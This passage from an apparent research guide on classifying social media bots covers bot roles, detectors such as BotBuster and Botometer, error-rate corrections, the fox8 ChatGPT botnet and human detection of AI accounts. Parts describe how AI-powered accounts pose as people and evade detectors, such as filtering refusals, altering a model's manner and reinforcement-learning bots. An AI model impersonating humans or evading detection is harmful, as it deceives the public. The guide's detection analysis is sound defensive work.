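s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

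A bot with a score near 1 clearly belongs in its group, one with a score near 0 is on the border, and one with a negative score is closer to another group than to its own. The average for the 18 Reddit types is 0.245. A bot with that score is about three quarters as far from its own group as from the nearest other group. The Wikipedia article *Silhouette (clustering)* gives a rule of thumb that an average above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 is reasonable and above 0.25 is weak, so the Reddit average is just below the threshold for weak.

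That may be a little harsh, since high scores are difficult to reach with 23 features. *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) gives a way to calculate the ceiling on a dataset's average score, which can be well below 1. Sun and colleagues do not report this ceiling, so 18 types could be close to the best grouping their data allow. If so, Reddit's bots don't fall into sharply separate types. The names are still useful for describing the population as a whole, but they are much less reliable for an individual bot, which may be almost as close to a different type.

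Groups can also be distinct without being roles. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026) sorted 41,300 posts from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, into five groups. The profile they generated for each group was much closer in meaning to that group's own posts than to the other groups' posts (average similarity of 0.71 versus 0.35). They describe the groups as types of agent, but they clustered the posts by meaning and did not use account names. The groups are therefore types of post, and one agent could have written posts in all five.

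### What happened to Reddit's bots

Most of the 18 types had appeared by 2016, and none had disappeared by 2026. Each type's share of active bots changed little, even as the total rose and fell. Some of this stability is to be expected, because Sun and colleagues gave each bot one type based on its whole history, so a bot that switched from jokes to politics would not show up as a change. A type also counts as active as long as one of its bots still posts, and the types average 188 bots each.

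Activity was much less steady. A single bot that supplied information about anime caused most of a jump in entertainment posts in May 2018. Conversational bots were most active in late 2020 and early 2021, when people ran GPT-2, an early language model, in subreddits where bots imitated Reddit users.

The number of active bots peaked during the coronavirus pandemic and began to fall at the start of 2022. This was more than a year before Reddit announced, in April 2023, that it would charge for its API, the interface through which outside programs read and post. The charges, which people often blame for the decline, took effect that July. They probably made it worse, because the bots' submissions dropped almost to zero just afterwards and only partly recovered.

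Some of the decline may come from the sample. A bot created in 2024 has had less time to collect ten votes than one created in 2018, and one of the two rating sites stopped operating in 2023. Sun and colleagues found no systematic trend in the other site's votes, which suggests that users there did not become less willing to vote, but newer bots are still at a disadvantage.

Automation on Reddit may not have declined either. Sun and colleagues left AutoModerator out of most of their analysis, but it is now roughly ten times as active as all the other bots in their data combined. When they include it, the fall in bot comments disappears. AutoModerator started as a community project, and Reddit built it into the platform around 2015. Volunteer moderators set its rules for their own subreddits, and it has taken over much of the work that separate governance bots used to do. The researchers worry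 that relying on one system leaves less room for experiment and makes Reddit more vulnerable if that system fails. Counting accounts can also be misleading, since AutoModerator would add only one to the total.

Covert bots are mostly missing from this history, partly because some delete their accounts early and partly because users have to notice a bot before they can vote on it. The absence of a covert propaganda type among the eighteen is therefore not evidence that Reddit has none. Language models make bots harder to notice, so the number of unrecognised bots could have been rising while the number of recognised ones fell. The data also leave out bots that never post in public, such as those that only send private messages.

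### Three earlier schemes

*Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* sorts bots into six boxes by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by how closely they imitate people (closely, or little if at all). Tom, the invented harbour pilot, goes in the box for malicious bots that imitate people closely, and QuakeAlert goes with the benign bots that don't. The scheme is quick to use, but it doesn't separate roles well, since an earthquake warning bot and a bot that edits Wikipedia share a box. Imitation is also largely a matter of persona, and the analyst often has to guess at intent.

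McBride, Gold and Stricklin (2020), in *Social Media Bots*, wrote for American special operations forces at the research organisation CNA. They list six activities:

- distributing content
- amplifying a message or user
- distorting the balance of a conversation
- hijacking a conversation
- flooding a conversation or account
- fracturing a large conversation into smaller ones

This list describes disruption more precisely than Ng and Carley's, because an analyst can look separately for hijacking, flooding and fracturing, which "chaos" lumps together. Its weakness is the unclear distinction between distributing and distorting. McBride and colleagues acknowledge that the two work in similar ways, and they classify each bot by its primary purpose. They count a network that invented an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant as distributing, and a network that cast doubt on reports of the journalist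 Jamal Khashoggi's murder as distorting. Both networks spread falsehoods, and it would be difficult to determine their roles from their posts alone.

Gorwa and Guilbeault avoid a fixed list because bots keep changing and the right categories depend on the analyst's purpose. They instead ask about a bot's structure, function and use. Ng's survey objects that this is very general and nests many questions inside each heading. The objection is fair for someone who has to sort thousands of accounts, but a regulator may find the questions more helpful than a list. A bot's structure shows which restrictions could work, since tighter API rules mainly affect bots that rely on the API. Its use shows whether a restriction is desirable.

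### Matching the scheme to the question

A short list of roles is enough for a study of how a rumour spreads. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) uses three: amplifiers, who mostly reshare; super-spreaders, whose original posts go viral; and coordinated accounts, which work in groups. An account can have more than one role, and the roles apply to people as well as bots. None of the roles covers correcting errors, but a study of who spreads falsehoods doesn't need one that does. Super-spreaders reach many people by definition, so it would be circular to report as a finding that they have the greatest reach.

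Ng and Carley's list of eight jobs is the best starting point for comparing what bots do across several events or platforms, with disclosure, subject and coordination recorded separately. For a study of disruption, McBride and colleagues' categories of hijacking, flooding and fracturing are useful additions.

Clustering makes more sense for a community whose bots nobody has catalogued, especially if the researchers can measure the behaviour they care about. It can also be a first step towards a classifier. *The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia* used an algorithm to group what Wikipedia's bots do into nine roles, then built a classifier from labelled data and applied it to 1,601 bots. Such a classifier can sort new bots into the existing roles, which makes comparisons over time easier.

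Five roles are enough to describe the earthquake conversation: announcing, reporting news, amplifying, arguing and correcting. Before applying them to thousands of accounts, the analyst should have two people separately classify the same hundred or so, allowing more than one role per account. If they often disagree about which accounts are arguing, for instance, the analyst should rewrite the definition of that role before counting the accounts that fit it.

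## Deciding which accounts are automated

After choosing a set of roles, an analyst may have a million accounts to sort, too many to inspect by hand. A detector picks out the likely bots by first measuring *features* of each account, such as its number of followers or the reading difficulty of its posts. A model trained on labeled accounts then converts these features into a bot score.

### From an account to a score

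*BotBuster* (Ng and Carley, 2023) describes a bot detector made up of five smaller models, which separately score an account's username, screen name (Twitter profiles have both), description, metadata and posts. The three that handle names and descriptions use BERT, an early language model that converts text into a list of 768 numbers. The metadata model uses counts of followers, posts and accounts followed, among other things. The post model combines the text with counts of likes, reposts and replies. The best version also measures sentiment, reading difficulty and the use of pronouns.

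Each model produces its own estimate, P₁ to P₅, and another small network assigns the weights:

P(bot) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄ + w₅P₅

The weights add up to 1. They came out nearly equal, with slightly more on posts and descriptions, which contain the most text.

BotBuster's main advantage over older detectors is that it can score an account even when part of the account's data is missing. It leaves out the corresponding model and uses a different set of weights. In Ng and Carley's test datasets, BotHunter could score only 55% of accounts on average, and Botometer, the Indiana University detector behind most published studies, could score only 52%. Botometer can't score suspended accounts, which are presumably more likely than most to be bots.

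Dani, the invented surfer, only reposts. BotBuster's post model ignores reposts, so it has no posts to analyze, and Dani's score depends on the other four models. If their estimates are 0.80, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.98 and the weights are equal, the score is 0.84. A person would notice the constant reposting first, but it affects the score only through the total number of posts.

Two rules assign scores without using the models. A verified Twitter account gets a score of 0, and an account with "bot" in its name or description gets a score of 1. The first rule made more sense in 2021, when Ng and Carley collected their data, than it does now. X has since sold verification to subscribers, so an operator can in effect buy a score of 0. The second rule works well for accounts such as WeatherBot, but Ng and Carley's example "xxUpdateBot" suggests that it matches the letters "bot" even inside a longer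 word. If so, it also mislabels people with names such as Talbot.

### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold flags fewer humans as bots but misses more bots. Published BotHunter studies had used several values. Ng, Robertson and Carley (2021), in *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores*, looked for a threshold at which accounts keep the same label as they post more. They collected tweets from 5,000 accounts every day for 150 days, starting in September 2020, and rescored the accounts as the tweets came in. They tried thresholds of 0.25, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75, and recommended 0.70.

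According to Ng's thesis, an analyst using BotHunter needs at least 10 days of posts or 20 posts to get a stable label. A stable score requires twice as much data, 20 days or 40 posts, because a score can drift, for example from 0.81 to 0.86, without changing the label. Ten days is a bare minimum, since the share of accounts whose label differed from their initial one also peaked then, at between 2% and 9%. BotBuster uses a threshold of 0.50, and its scores settle after about 36 posts.

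A stable label can still be wrong. A detector that classified everyone as human would be perfectly stable but miss every bot. A retired teacher who posts a Bible verse at six every morning may be mislabeled as a bot on both day 10 and day 150 because the behavior that misled the detector hasn't changed. At a threshold of 0.70, BotHunter initially classified almost half of the study's 5,000 accounts as bots, but the researchers had no independent labels and so could not determine how many accounts it had classified wrongly.

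### What errors do to a count

To count mistakes, somebody has to compare the detector's labels with labels from people. Ng did this for BotBuster and published the results as shares of all the accounts tested:

| | BotBuster flags it | BotBuster does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| People label it a bot | 13.0% (true positives) | 12.3% (false negatives) |
| People label it human | 13.3% (false positives) | 61.4% (true negatives) |

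Three rates follow from the table:

- precision = 13.0 / (13.0 + 13.3) ≈ 49%
- recall = 13.0 / (13.0 + 12.3) ≈ 51%
- false positive rate = 13.3 / (13.3 + 61.4) ≈ 18%

BotBuster missed about half of the bots, and about half of the accounts it flagged were human. It classified 74.4% of all accounts correctly, slightly less than the 74.7% that a detector would get by classifying every account as human.

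Ng writes that the samples contained equal proportions of bots and humans, but bots make up only 25.3% of the accounts in the table (13.0 + 12.3). Either the description or the table is wrong, or the thesis omits a step between them. The rates can still illustrate the arithmetic, but they are not reliable enough to quote as BotBuster's established performance.

Suppose an analyst runs a detector with these error rates on 10,000 accounts, none of which is a bot. It flags about 1,780 people, and a careless study reports that 18% of the accounts are bots. More generally, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the true share of bots, the detector flags a share *q* of the sample:

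q = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the detector flags 20% of a sample, the corrected share is (0.200 − 0.178) / (0.514 − 0.178), or about 6.5%. The next table applies the same error rates to three samples of 10,000 accounts.

| Bots in the sample | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,530 | 1,300 | 1,330 | 2,630 | 49% |
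| 654 | 336 | 1,664 | 2,000 | 17% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,780 | 1,780 | 0% |

Precision falls as bots become rarer, even with the same detector. In the middle row, five out of six flagged accounts belong to people. An analyst who assigned bot roles to those 2,000 accounts would mostly be describing human behaviour.

This calculation is an illustration, not a re-estimate of any study. Ng and Carley used BotHunter on different data to find that a fifth of accounts are bots, and BotHunter's error rates on that data could be higher or lower. The correction is also very sensitive to those rates. An observed 20% would correct to about 14% with a false positive rate of 15%, and to zero with a false positive rate of 20%.

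The analyst therefore needs error rates from accounts like the ones in the study. The way to get them is to label a random sample by hand, including accounts that the detector did not flag. Ng did something similar for a Telegram version of BotBuster. Two people labelled 2,767 accounts and agreed closely (κ = 0.92). Against their labels, BotBuster's F1 was 72%. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number:

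F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is convenient for comparing detectors, but readers can't recover the false positive rate from it. If a study reports only F1, they can't use it to correct the study's count of automated accounts.

### The case against detectors

Botometer has drawn most of the criticism because so many researchers relied on it. *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) examines Botometer scores collected over three months for 4,134 English- and German-language accounts already verified as bots or humans. It finds the scores imprecise, especially outside English, even though some of the accounts had been in Botometer's training data, which should have made the test easier.

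Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, with a threshold of 0.5, it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 this had dropped to 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans. In the same month, Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, who were less likely to have been added in this way. It also missed 61% of the bots collected by Botwiki, a catalogue of bots.

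Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study of German political parties' Twitter followers. The original researchers had reported that 9.9% of these followers were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Twenty months later, using Botometer and the same threshold, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, inspected every 2,500th one, 109 in all, and found no social bots. As a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n. If their inspection was sound, fewer than about 3% of the flagged accounts were probably social bots.

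Their definition of a social bot is narrow: an automated account must pose as a person and try to manipulate opinion. They excluded some partly automated accounts, such as ones that reposted automatically, which count as bots under Ng and Carley's broader definition. The broader definition would still not justify most of Botometer's flags, because the vast majority of the flagged accounts showed no trace of automation. A more serious objection is that a well-made bot could also pass inspection, but then the only evidence that these accounts were bots is the score that the inspection was meant to check.

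Gallwitz and Kreil's theoretical argument is fair for a raw count of bots but goes too far when applied to a corrected one. They call this way of estimating the share of bots circular, because the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. The correction formula can be used without knowing that share in advance, because it relies on *r* and *f*, which a hand-labelled sample can supply. It works at any threshold where *r* and *f* differ. The studies they criticise mostly relied on the scores alone.

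The labelled accounts used to train detectors are also a problem. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays and colleagues found that very simple rules do nearly as well as elaborate models on most of the standard datasets, which suggests that high accuracy partly reflects how researchers collected the accounts. In BotBuster's training data, for example, three of the ten Twitter datasets contain only bots, one contains only humans, and 65% of all the bots come from a single collection about the 2018 American midterm elections. A model could do well on these data by recognising which collection an account came from. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data consists of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the researchers who collected them never claimed they were automated.

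### How the builders reply

Detector builders accept much of this. *Detection of Novel Social Bots* (2020), by a team that included several of Botometer's developers, acknowledges that detectors do much worse on kinds of bots missing from their training data. To address this, the team trained a separate classifier for each kind of bot and gave each account the highest score that any of them returned. This raised F1 on unfamiliar accounts by 56% on average, though a detector that starts badly can improve that much and still make many mistakes. In May 2022, Botometer still gave both of President Biden's accounts 3.8 out of 5.

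Ng and Carley tested BotBuster on TwiBot-20, a dataset it was not trained on. Its F1 was 61%, compared with 49% for BotHunter and 21% for Botometer. A detector built for TwiBot-20 reached 85%, so a detector's F1 may fall by more than 20 points on unfamiliar accounts. Ng and Carley acknowledge that the people who labelled the training accounts may have made mistakes. *BotMoE* (2023), a later detector, uses different models for different Twitter communities, on the grounds that BotBuster wrongly treats bots as alike in all of them. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) recommends combining several kinds of evidence and updating the models regularly.

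These improvements may produce better scores, but a raw count of flagged accounts is still unreliable. The critics' evidence is strongest against studies that ran Botometer, picked a threshold and reported a percentage. It is weaker against using a detector to list accounts for people to check, where a false positive wastes only a few minutes. Researchers still cite the disputed percentages. For example, Rodič's 2025 review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, cites a rise in German bot activity from 7.1% to 9.9%, a result that Gallwitz and Kreil had failed to replicate three years earlier.

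### The botnet that gave itself away

Language models remove some of the signs that older detectors rely on, such as repetitive text. The best-known example is fox8, a network of ChatGPT-powered Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer (2023) described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They found it because its operator carelessly let the bots tweet ChatGPT's stock refusals, which identified their source as an AI language model.

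Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most were probably not bots. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 appeared to belong to people quoting or reposting ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, one of them called fox8.news. Yang and Menczer then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three.

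Individually, these accounts looked ordinary. They had 74 followers on average, posted stolen selfies, and produced original tweets, replies and reposts in roughly equal numbers. Botometer detected almost none of them. GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, gave their tweets near-zero probabilities of being machine-written, even when the text revealed that ChatGPT had written them. The accounts were easier to recognise as a group, because they followed and replied to one another far more than strangers would.

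OpenAI's own text classifier did better in the first test. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated the 1,140 bots from 1,140 humans, which gave an F1 of 0.84. When they applied the method to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 highest scorers by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. "Thank you" and "amen", for example, both scored above the threshold. Most of the 815 were probably people, because Yang and Menczer believed such bots were still rare on Twitter, whereas half of the accounts in the first test were bots.

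Searching for refusals also selects for careless operators. A filter for a few phrases would have kept fox8's refusals off Twitter, and an operator using an open model that never refuses wouldn't need a filter. The accounts researchers know most about are therefore likely to be among the easiest to find.

### How well people spot AI accounts

People are not a reliable substitute for software. The volunteers in *LLMs Among Us* were right only 42% of the time, even though they could talk to the accounts they were judging. In a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic and colleagues showed social media posts to over 1,000 people and asked them which ones bots had written. The participants could not question the accounts or look at their profiles. They also did badly, even though they knew that bots were present.

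In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell AI-written Reddit discussions from real ones and described the clues they had used. These included excessive politeness, a lack of slang and swearing, reluctance to take a clear side, and too much agreement with other users. Longer conversations were no easier to judge than shorter ones. Many of these clues concern a model's default manner, which an operator can change, for example by instructing the model to have Tom, the invented harbour pilot, swear and take sides from his first post.

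Judging one post is also different from encountering bots over several days. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 human participants and 80 bots. The bots used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn to spread their message without triggering a detector. Only 86 of the participants were active, and they could report accounts they suspected every day.

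Participants did not get better at identifying bots over the five days, during which nobody told them whether their reports were right. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Several reports were stronger evidence than one: 47% of the accounts with a single report were bots, compared with 86% of those with four, though only seven accounts had exactly four. When the researchers gave more weight to people with better records, the pooled reports had a precision of 0.672 and a recall of 0.513. A platform could use this weighting only if it checked its users' reports, because the weights depend on knowing whose reports were right.

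BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20, had lower precision (0.564) but higher recall (0.600) on the same bots. Those figures and its overall accuracy of 0.558 imply that it also flagged about 49% of the humans. People and detectors hardly agreed on which accounts were bots (κ was below 0.09), so each could catch bots that the other missed. La Gatta and colleagues found that combining the two worked better than either alone.

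### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Some recent detectors appear to be highly accurate. Wang and colleagues report that their TRACE-Bot is 98.46% accurate on the fox8 dataset and 97.50% on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated accounts. TRACE-Bot writes each account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and measures how far a compression program can shrink it. A repetitive string such as OPROPROPR shrinks more than a varied one. TRACE-Bot combines this measure with the account's profile and with scores from two programs that detect AI-written text.

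A detector could achieve the fox8 result by separating accounts by subject or date, without learning anything general about language models. All the bots in the dataset come from one botnet that mostly promoted cryptocurrency in 2023, while the human accounts come from collections made years before ChatGPT existed.

It is also uncertain which accounts Wang and colleagues used. They describe the dataset as containing over 9,000 accounts and 12,000 tweets, which matches Yang and Menczer's original search rather than the finished dataset of 1,140 bots and 1,140 humans. Most of the accounts in the original search probably belonged to people. The description may just be a mistake, but if it is accurate, TRACE-Bot may mostly have learned to recognise people who quote ChatGPT.

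Results are more modest on TwiBot-22, a broader dataset of a million Twitter users. In *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, Veit and Lones (2025) trained models for the task that were 76–77% accurate when given only account metadata. They also tested three small general-purpose language models, which were 30–57% accurate. One of these gave no usable answer for 45% of the accounts. Adding each user's three latest tweets made the general-purpose models less accurate. Today's best models are far larger and might do much better.

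Even an accuracy of 77% is hard to interpret, because TwiBot-22 generated its labels by combining hand-written rules with the output of other classifiers. When a new detector disagrees with a label, the detector may be right.

La Gatta and colleagues' results suggest that recent examples matter at least as much as the detector's design. When they retrained detectors on accounts from their own experiment, the F1 score of one based on a large language model rose from 0.48 to 0.75. An analyst facing a new campaign does not yet have such examples, so the researchers ran their main comparison without them.

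### Detection without free data from X

Examples have been harder to get since 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers. That year, Yang and Menczer warned that repeating their analysis or finding new bots of the same kind might become impossible. The field had depended heavily on Twitter. Rodič found 534 publications on bots and false information and analysed 49 of them, and Twitter stood out among platforms in their titles and keywords.

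Older datasets have lost value too. Twitter's rules allowed the main public collection of labelled accounts to include only account IDs, so each new team had to download the profiles and posts again. When Ng and Carley did this in July 2021, some of the accounts had disappeared or become private. Botometer, which fetched each account live, could score only 1.3% of the accounts in their largest dataset. A team that has no old copy and can't afford access today has only the account IDs to work with.

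Researchers test new detectors on old accounts. TRACE-Bot dates from 2026, but its real-world data are from 2023. The conventional detectors in La Gatta and colleagues' comparison were trained on datasets from 2011, 2017 and 2020 before they were retrained. Simulations help somewhat, because researchers know exactly which simulated accounts are bots, but simulations can't show what bot operators on X are doing now.

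The platforms have current data, but Hays and colleagues point out that the companies keep their detection methods secret and may have reasons to misrepresent how many bots they host. While Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter in 2022, the company said that bots made up less than 5% of its monetizable users, and Musk said the figure was much higher. Outsiders could not check either claim. Researchers can pay for a sample of posts from X and run a detector on it, but measuring the detector's error rates is harder because the people who label the accounts need to see each account's history, and a few posts under one hashtag are rarely enough.

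## Assigning a role to each account

After a detector produces a list of likely bots, the analyst still has to work out what each one does. Analysts usually turn the definition of each role into a rule that a program can check. For example, a rule might define an amplifier as an account whose posts are at least 80% reposts. The program tests every account against every rule, so an account can have several roles or none.

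Ng describes a sign for each of the fifteen roles but gives exact numbers for only a few. Those numbers come from separate studies of different events on Twitter, so an analyst working on another platform should treat them as starting points.

### Rules for profiles and posts

The self-declared rule applies to any account with the word "bot" in its username, screen name or description. It misses QuakeAlert, the invented earthquake account, because its description uses the word "automated" instead. It also wrongly includes people who describe themselves as "not a bot". One of Ng and Carley's three examples of the role is @GothBotAlice, which could be an automated account or a person's nickname.

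Ng and Carley (2024) developed the news rule in *Deflating the Chinese Balloon* for tweets about the balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. A bot counts as a news bot if its profile contains the word "news" or, failing that, if a classifier finds that 90% of its tweets look like headlines. The researchers trained the classifier on 100,000 headlines from 2010 to 2020 and 100,000 tweets by 3,298 people, including politicians, celebrities, the researchers themselves and their friends. The classifier was 92.3% accurate.

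The profile test will wrongly catch a bot whose biography complains about "fake news". The 90% test is also flawed. Ng and Carley chose 90% to match the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy is how often the classifier is right about a single tweet, while the 90% is the share of an account's tweets that must look like news. If the classifier recognises 92.3% of headlines, a bot with ten tweets, all of them headlines, will pass only about 82% of the time.

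Bots with very few tweets are a bigger problem. The balloon study's counts add up to 3,707 news bots with 7,382 tweets, or about two each. A bot with a single tweet is labeled a news bot if that tweet resembles a headline, and the classifier would mistake about 8% of ordinary tweets for headlines if its errors are evenly spread. One of the study's sample news tweets begins "#USA is under attack" and speculates about bioweapons. This is commentary rather than a headline, though the account may have qualified through its profile.

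The repeater rule comes from a study of tweets from 2021 about human rights in Xinjiang. According to Ng, a program sorted the tweets alphabetically and checked, within a 48-hour period, whether each had the same text as the one before it. An account that repeated tweets at least three times was a repeater, and the study found a network of 114 repeaters.

Sorting is quick because it puts identical texts side by side, but it separates texts that begin differently. "The dam has cracked" and "BREAKING: the dam has cracked" could be thousands of lines apart. An analyst could catch near-copies with a measure Ng uses elsewhere in the thesis, which counts tweets that are at least 80% similar. But this would also catch more innocent accounts, such as QuakeAlert and people who send the same plea to several politicians.

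For amplifiers, Ng refers to "excessive sharing" without saying how much is excessive. The natural measure is the share of an account's posts that are reposts, with a cut-off that the analyst chooses and reports. Many people rarely write their own posts, so a human account that the detector has wrongly flagged as a bot may well be labelled an amplifier. An account that reposts balloon news but writes its own posts about football will also look like a pure amplifier if researchers collect only tweets with a balloon hashtag. The rule also needs a minimum number of posts, because an account whose only post is a repost has a share of 100%.

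### Bridging bots

To find bridging bots, Ng and Carley built a network of the accounts in the balloon conversation, linking two accounts if one had reposted, quoted, mentioned or replied to the other. They divided the network into clusters using the Louvain method, which moves accounts between clusters as long as this increases the share of ties inside clusters relative to chance. They counted bots that straddled two clusters as bridging bots, and found 592 among roughly 47,800 bots.

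The published rule for bridges sets no minimum number of ties to another cluster. If one is enough, a bot that once replied to an account in another cluster counts as a bridge. The clusters themselves can also vary, because the Louvain method can give different results when it processes the accounts in a different order. An analyst should run it several times and classify as bridges only the bots that connect clusters in most runs.

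A share would be better than a yes-or-no test. Carragher, Herdrich and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs*, propose one for websites, and it adapts easily to accounts:

bridge share = ties to accounts in other clusters / (1 + all ties)

The added 1 prevents division by zero and lowers the scores of accounts with little data. An account whose only tie is to another cluster scores 0.5, while one with 99 such ties and no others scores 0.99.

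### Cyborgs and detector noise

Most of these rules use what an account posts, but the cyborg rule uses changes in the account's bot score. Ng counts an account as a cyborg if its label changes between "bot" and "human" more than three times, with the score moving by more than 0.10 between labels. The score should rise when software is posting and fall when a person takes over.

*Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper about campaigns that use software to coordinate real people's accounts, summarises the study behind this definition. The study covered 3.1 million Twitter users and found that cyborgs typically belonged to genuine activists and public figures who automated some of their posting. This finding is plausible, but a detector with erratic scores could produce the same changing labels.

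Suppose an account never changes how it posts, and its weekly scores are independent and normally distributed around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the threshold is also 0.70, the label has an even chance of changing each week. About 61% of those changes also involve a move of more than 0.10, so about 31% of week-to-week comparisons meet both conditions. Twenty weeks contain nineteen comparisons, so the account would average nearly six qualifying changes and be classified as a cyborg even though its behavior stayed the same.

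The rule also has no time limit, so the longer an analyst watches, the more accounts will count as cyborgs. In Ng's tests of BotHunter, about 13% of accounts changed label at a threshold of 0.75. Genuine cyborgs are probably harder to score than other accounts because, as Gorwa and Guilbeault warn, any human activity can be enough to make a detector unreliable. Unstable scores may therefore be evidence that an account is a cyborg, but they aren't proof by themselves.

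To separate the two explanations, the analyst can split each week's posts randomly in half and score the halves separately. If the two halves of one week differ as much as two different weeks do, the changes are probably noise. The analyst can also check which software sent the posts, where the platform provides that information. Ng and Carley's example of a cyborg, @IAM__Network, posted through several programs, including Blog2Social and Microsoft Power Platform, which is more direct evidence of automation than a fluctuating score. Their example comes from a single week of tweets averaging fewer than two per user, so most accounts in the data could not have changed label four times.

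### BEND as a measure

Two roles, social influence and chaos, rely on BEND, the list of sixteen manoeuvres, and the rule for bridging bots can use it too.

Hicks (2025), in *AI-Enabled Social Cyber Maneuver Detection and Creation*, explains how two programs produce the scores. NetMapper first counts cues in the text of each post, such as pronouns, abusive words and emotional words. ORA-PRO then combines these cues with data about the sender's network and reports which manoeuvres each message and account appears to use. In the balloon study, for example, many first-person pronouns indicated *engage*, many connectives indicated *explain*, and joyful words and exclamation marks indicated *excite*. *Bridge* depended on mentions or hashtags that connect different groups.

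A post that reads "I'm so proud of our wonderful officials!!!" would therefore probably score high on both engage and excite, even if the author were being sarcastic about the dam.

Hicks's main criticism is that the scores measure the wrong thing. BEND defines its manoeuvres by their effects, so boosting a group means making it larger or better connected. But the software infers the manoeuvre from the message, whether or not the group changed. A high score can therefore show that an account uses the language of disruption without showing that it disrupted anything.

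Outsiders can't easily check the scores either, because the original formulas are proprietary. Carragher and colleagues ran the software on a network of think-tank websites and compared the results with the actual links. Every site scored zero for *back*, which should reflect support for other members of a group, although several sites linked to others in their group. The two sites with the highest bridge scores had no links outside their group. This is a serious failure, but the software wasn't built for websites and may do better with social media accounts.

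In the balloon study, the scores for all eight negative manoeuvres were close to zero. Ng and Carley analysed only the positive ones because they reasoned that diplomacy is mostly about improving a country's image. But the conversation was about an alleged spy balloon that many users wanted shot down, so one would expect some dismay. If the software rarely detects hostility, above-average BEND scores are even less reliable as a sign of chaos than they first seemed, because they will mostly identify enthusiastic or well-connected accounts.

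Most of this evidence, favourable and unfavourable, comes from one research group. Carley co-wrote the website paper and chaired the committees for Ng's and Hicks's theses. According to the Information Professionals Association's *#57 Carley on Social Cybersecurity and the BEND Framework*, she is chief executive of Netanomics, whose website offers NetMapper. The group has acknowledged several of the weaknesses, but a study that assigns roles using BEND still needs its own hand-labelled accounts to show that the scores measure the behaviour that the role names describe.

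### One account and two roles

Bay Digest is an invented account whose biography reads "Headlines from the coast, day and night". Over six weeks it publishes 200 posts, of which 164 are reposts and 36 are its own. Its weekly bot scores are 0.83, 0.68, 0.74, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.84. The next table applies the rules that don't need BEND. No published cut-offs exist for amplifying and bridging, so a careful analyst would state in the notes that they chose these values themselves.

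| Rule | Cut-off | Bay Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | "Bot" in the profile | Absent | No |
| News | "News" in the profile, or 90% of posts judged headlines | Absent; 184 of 200 posts (92%) | Yes |
| Repeater | At least 3 repeats within 48 hours | 2 repeats | No |
| Amplifier | At least 80% reposts | 164 of 200 posts (82%) | Yes |
| Bridging | Bridge share of at least 0.20 | 9 of 164 ties; 9 / 165 ≈ 0.05 | No |
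| Cyborg | More than 3 label changes, each above 0.10 | 2 changes, of 0.15 and 0.06 | No |

Bay Digest is both a news bot and an amplifier, which makes sense for an account that mostly passes on other people's headlines. If the analyst raises the amplifier cut-off from 80% to 85%, it becomes only a news bot, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Counting or excluding reposts can matter as much as the choice of cut-off. The published news rule refers to a user's tweets without specifying whether these include reposts. If 30 of Bay Digest's own 36 posts look like headlines, its headline share without reposts is 83%, so it no longer counts as a news bot, only as an amplifier.

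A study should therefore report every role that applies and how often roles occur together. Suppose the full sample contains 1,000 bots:

| | Amplifier | Not an amplifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not news | 260 | 540 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The study can then report that 20% of the bots are news bots, 34% are amplifiers and 8% are both. In total, 46% of the bots have at least one of these roles. Adding the first two figures would give 54%, because it counts the bots with both roles twice. The overlap in the table is only slightly larger than expected by chance. If the roles were unrelated, about 200 × 340 / 1,000 = 68 bots would have both, compared with the 80 observed.

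The analyst should publish the same table at two or three cut-offs. If the number of amplifiers falls from 340 to 310 when the cut-off rises to 85%, the finding is fairly robust. If it falls to 90, the count depends mostly on the choice of cut-off.

### Overlap in the Russia-Ukraine data

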